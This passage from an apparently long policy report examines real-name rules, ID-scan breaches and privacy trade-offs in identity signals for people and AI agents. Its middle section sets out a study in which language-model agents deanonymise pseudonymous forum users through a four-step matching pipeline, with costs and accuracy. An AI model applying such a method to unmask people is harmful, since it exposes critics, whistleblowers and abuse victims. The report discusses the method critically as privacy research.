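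The rule probably reduced swearing on the first forum, from about one post in 19 to one in 27, but it is less clear whose behaviour improved. In the totals, the people who posted most accounted for most of the change. But when Cho and Kim followed individuals who had sworn before the rule, the heavy posters became more likely to swear again. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, a study of comments on Korean political news, found that compulsory verification increased hostile comments.

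### Did it deter lawful speech?

The evidence on this is mixed too. Cho and Kim found no fall in the number of people posting on the nickname forum. The number of posts dropped at first but later rose well above its old level, apparently because of political events. However, people who had posted only once before the rule were less likely to come back.

The Korean-language study *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (2010) found fewer posts, comments and participants after the real-name rule took effect, and more people deleting what they had written. Cho and Kim point out that the study covered only ten days on either side of the change. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* found a clear short-term drop in comments on Daum, a leading web portal, and signs of a longer decline.

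People may also post less even when nobody asks for their name. Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, studied a website that began showing each user's past comments. Malicious comments fell, but so did every other kind. This drawback comes from linkability alone, since the change made it easier to connect a person's comments to one another without revealing who she was.

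These studies count comments, so they can't show what people decided not to write. But a rule that reduces comments of every kind almost certainly deters some lawful ones.

### The 2011 breach and the court's decision

In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of the South Korean sites Nate and Cyworld, AP's *SKorea* (2011) reported. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The data included names, phone numbers, passwords and resident registration numbers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers get personal information on 35 million South Korean users*.

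Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argued that the real-name law had made the breach worse. It may have, but Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites were already checking identities at sign-up, so the law isn't entirely to blame. The breach also weakened the checks, because someone with a stolen name and registration number had the main details needed to comment as somebody else.

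The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule on 23 August 2012. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim but found the rule excessive, for several reasons:

- **There were milder remedies.** Police could trace offenders through IP addresses, sites could remove illegal posts, and victims could sue.
- **The benefit was doubtful.** The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts, and Korean users could simply move to foreign websites.
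- **It silenced people.** Users who weren't sure what the law prohibited might choose not to post. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number couldn't use the most common check at all.
- **It created a risk of leaks.** Sites had to store identity data for long periods, whether or not anyone had done anything wrong.

The first reason depends on IP addresses, which can also identify people and which sites have to keep if the police are to use them. But the police would normally look up an address only after a complaint, whereas the rule collected everyone's identity in advance, so the court was right to see a difference in that respect.

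The decision didn't rule out every such check. A separate rule for comments during election periods lasted longer, and Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* credited its removal with improving internet freedom. The court later upheld identity checks on public institutions' message boards by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

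### Leaked identity documents

The chat platform Discord had an outside company review appeals from users who disputed a decision about their age. Some of these users sent photos of their government IDs. In October 2025, Discord announced that hackers had breached a customer-support supplier and that about 70,000 users might have had their ID photos exposed. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

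On 1 September 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs (2026) reported a much larger leak, in which a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences, including his own. He searched for friends and relatives with their permission, and the nine he found had all been travelling on or close to the dates on their scans. Several had rented cars from Hertz. Krebs and his mother had handed their licences to a Hertz clerk together, and their scans were timestamped seconds apart. The evidence pointed to IDScan.net, which checks IDs for car rental companies, cannabis shops and other businesses.

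IDScan confirmed a breach three days later in a notice on its website. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, found that the company had told search engines not to list the page. IDScan later told state authorities that the hackers had taken at least 13 to 15 million licences, according to Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. That is about a tenth of what the sellers claimed, but a blank search of Nexus returned roughly as many records as it advertised, and IDScan was still investigating.

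The scans that Krebs traced came from shop counters, so they aren't direct evidence about identity checks for online accounts, but the files are much the same. A stolen scan can help a criminal open a line of credit, and its timestamp can show when the ID's owner was at a particular counter. One researcher told Krebs he worried about people in witness protection or fleeing violent partners, because others could still recognize their faces after they changed their names.

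In November, six members of Congress wrote to urge IDScan and four other companies to collect, keep and share less personal data. The companies included Clear and Persona, which have checked IDs for LinkedIn and Reddit. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) also describes a study of more than two dozen sellers of ID-checking kiosks. Many published nothing about how long they kept images, and often let their customers decide.

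### Matching pseudonyms to people

People who never show an ID can still reveal who they are through what they post. Identifying them this way used to take an investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do it cheaply.

Researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's activity and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent then searched the web for each person and correctly named 226, or 67%. Of the names it gave, 90% were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4, so a government could try to unmask a thousand critics for a few thousand dollars.

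These users hadn't been hiding, which probably made them easier to find. The researchers also tested the agent on redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine, and it named the wrong person twice. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the figures are less certain.

In a larger test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Picking one account out of 89,000 takes only 16.4 bits, half of what it takes to find someone in the whole world. The method had four steps:

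1. A model extracted facts about each person, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software converted each set of facts into a list of numbers, with similar people getting similar lists, and picked the 100 closest accounts.
3. One model chose the best match or declined to choose. A stronger model then compared the pair.
4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the researchers discarded matches below a threshold.

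With the threshold set so that 99% of the remaining matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compared fixed attributes, such as cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

A test on Reddit shows how small facts together make a person easier to identify. The researchers tried to match people's posts in a general film forum to their posts in smaller ones, using only the films mentioned. With 90% of matches correct, they found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

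Even in the Hacker News test, more than half of the people stayed hidden at the strictest threshold, so Lermen and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that pseudonyms no longer provide meaningful protection. But a whistleblower can't know in advance whether she will be identified, and she can't delete the copies others have made of her old posts, so a better model may identify her next year.

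Limits on bulk downloads would make such searches harder. AI companies could also train models to refuse, but each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. The method is also much more dangerous to honest people than to impostors. The facts in the Ohio account's posts are invented, so they lead to nobody.

### Writing style as a signal

Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on what people said. They suggest combining this with stylometry, the older study of how people write, including how often they use common words and how they build sentences.

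A platform could use writing style to infer who is behind an account. A sudden change might show that an account had been sold, and a familiar style might reveal that a banned user had returned. Style would be a weak signal for agents, because a language model can write each account's posts in a different style. A person can use a model to disguise their style too. An exile could ask one to rewrite her posts, but any street or job she mentions could still identify her. If thousands of people let the same model polish their writing, a platform might mistake them for one actor.

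### Tracing people through their agents

An agent's requests can reveal more than its owner's browsing would. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who visits several airline websites. Her visits show an interest in flying, but her instructions to an agent might also reveal a medical condition, a price limit and a job interview that she is hiding from her employer.

Anna's train ticket raises a smaller version of this problem. The railway can see from her permission that she will pay up to €80, and if it sets prices for each customer, it could charge her exactly that. It would be better if her agent could prove that a fare was within her limit without revealing the limit. The zero-knowledge proofs behind personhood credentials could in principle allow this.

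Flanagan also asks whether a site needs the identity of the software, of one running copy or of the person behind it. A site can often confirm that an agent has permission without learning who granted it. She worries most that an identifier meant to build trust in the agent will let different sites connect one person's activities.

How far they can do so depends on what the identifier covers:

| Identifier | What sites can link | What they can do about abuse |
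|---|---|---|
| One for the operator | Visits by any of the operator's customers, without telling the customers apart | Limit or block the operator |
| One for the agent, used everywhere | All the agent's visits, if sites compare records | Warn one another about it |
| One for each site | The agent's visits to that site only | Ban it there |
| One for each task | The steps of one task, across sites | Reconstruct the task, but not recognise the agent next time |

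An operator's identifier protects its users' privacy only if the operator has many of them. A site needs about 20 more bits to single out Anna if Helper has a million customers, but just over three if it has ten. Someone who runs her own agent from her own web domain is the operator's only user, so the operator's identifier is enough to single her out.

The second kind is the riskiest. It may start as a meaningless number, but once the railway has put Anna's name on a ticket, the railway knows the number is hers. If a clinic and a job site see the same number, any of the three could share her name with the others.

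Separate identifiers for each site look like the best default for shops and forums, because each site can still ban an agent that misbehaves. They don't stop sites from linking a user's activity if the agent gives every site the same email address or card number. One identifier per task suits jobs that span several sites, where an investigator has to connect the steps, as in the fraud with three sub-agents.

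Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that before anyone can be held accountable for harm by an AI, somebody has to work out which AI did it. This is hard because agents can copy themselves, split and merge. The need to identify the AI is a good reason to keep records, but it doesn't mean every site has to recognise the agent. Helper could give each site a different identifier and act as the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggest, naming a customer only when a court orders it. Helper would then hold a list worth stealing, so it should delete entries once the time for complaints has passed.

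### Ranking the signals

The table lists the signals from most to least revealing. The order is a judgement that gives most weight to information that leads to a name or that people can't change. It assumes typical use, and some designs reveal more or less.

| Signal | What the public sees | What the relying site learns | What an issuer or other record-keeper may hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Document and face check | Nothing, or a badge | The result, sometimes a name or birthdate | The document and the face |
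| 2. Posting history | Every public post | The same, plus login records | Copies of the posts |
| 3. Employer or domain check | Often the employer or domain | The same, sometimes a work email address | The employee's or domain owner's name |
| 4. Payment card | Nothing, or a paid badge | A reference to the card | The customer's name and payments |
| 5. Phone code | Usually nothing | A number that other sites may have too | Often the customer's name |
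| 6. Delegation | Nothing | What the principal wants, and the limits | The principal's name, possibly the sites visited |
| 7. Content credential | The device or program, possibly the time and place | The same | The certificate holder's details |
| 8. Typing and browser traits | Nothing | Habits and device details | The same, if another company does the detection |
| 9. Account location | A country or region | IP addresses | The internet customer's name |
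| 10. Signed agent request | Nothing | The operator | The customer and the task |
| 11. Personhood credential | Nothing, or that a person holds the account | A pseudonym for that site | Proof of identity or an iris code, but not where the person uses the credential |
| 12. Anonymous rate-limit token | Nothing | That an accepted issuer vouched for the user | That the user qualified for tokens |

Content credentials vary the most in what they reveal. A newsroom can remove nearly everything from them before publication, but a photograph that keeps its exact time and place can reveal far more than a profile that lists a country.

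A signal can reveal a lot about its user and still be easy to defeat. A phone code gives the site an honest user's number, but an impostor can buy a code for a few cents. A personhood credential reveals much less and makes it much harder for one person to open a thousand accounts.

### When privacy weakens accountability

Privacy makes it harder to find a person afterwards, for example to sue a fraudster. Using a separate pseudonym on each site also lets a scammer banned from one site start again on another. If everyone used the same identifier everywhere, sites could share warnings about scammers, but they could also track every honest user.

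Users give up little privacy when a site only needs to limit what each person does, as when the concert venue sells at most four tickets per person. A site that has to keep children out needs to know only that a user is over 18, not her birthday or address.

Companies can also usually delete ID images after a check without losing much. A car rental company may need the driver's name and licence number if the car disappears, but it has much less use for infrared and ultraviolet scans a year after the car is returned. A bank investigating a forged document might want the image for longer, which is a reason to set a deletion deadline rather than keep everything.

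Sometimes people give up privacy and gain little accountability. If X made every American show a passport before posting about an election, the man behind the Ohio account could rent a verified account from someone in Columbus. The police might find the person who rented it to him, but he would still be abroad. X, or the company that checks passports for it, would also have a new collection of passport records to protect.
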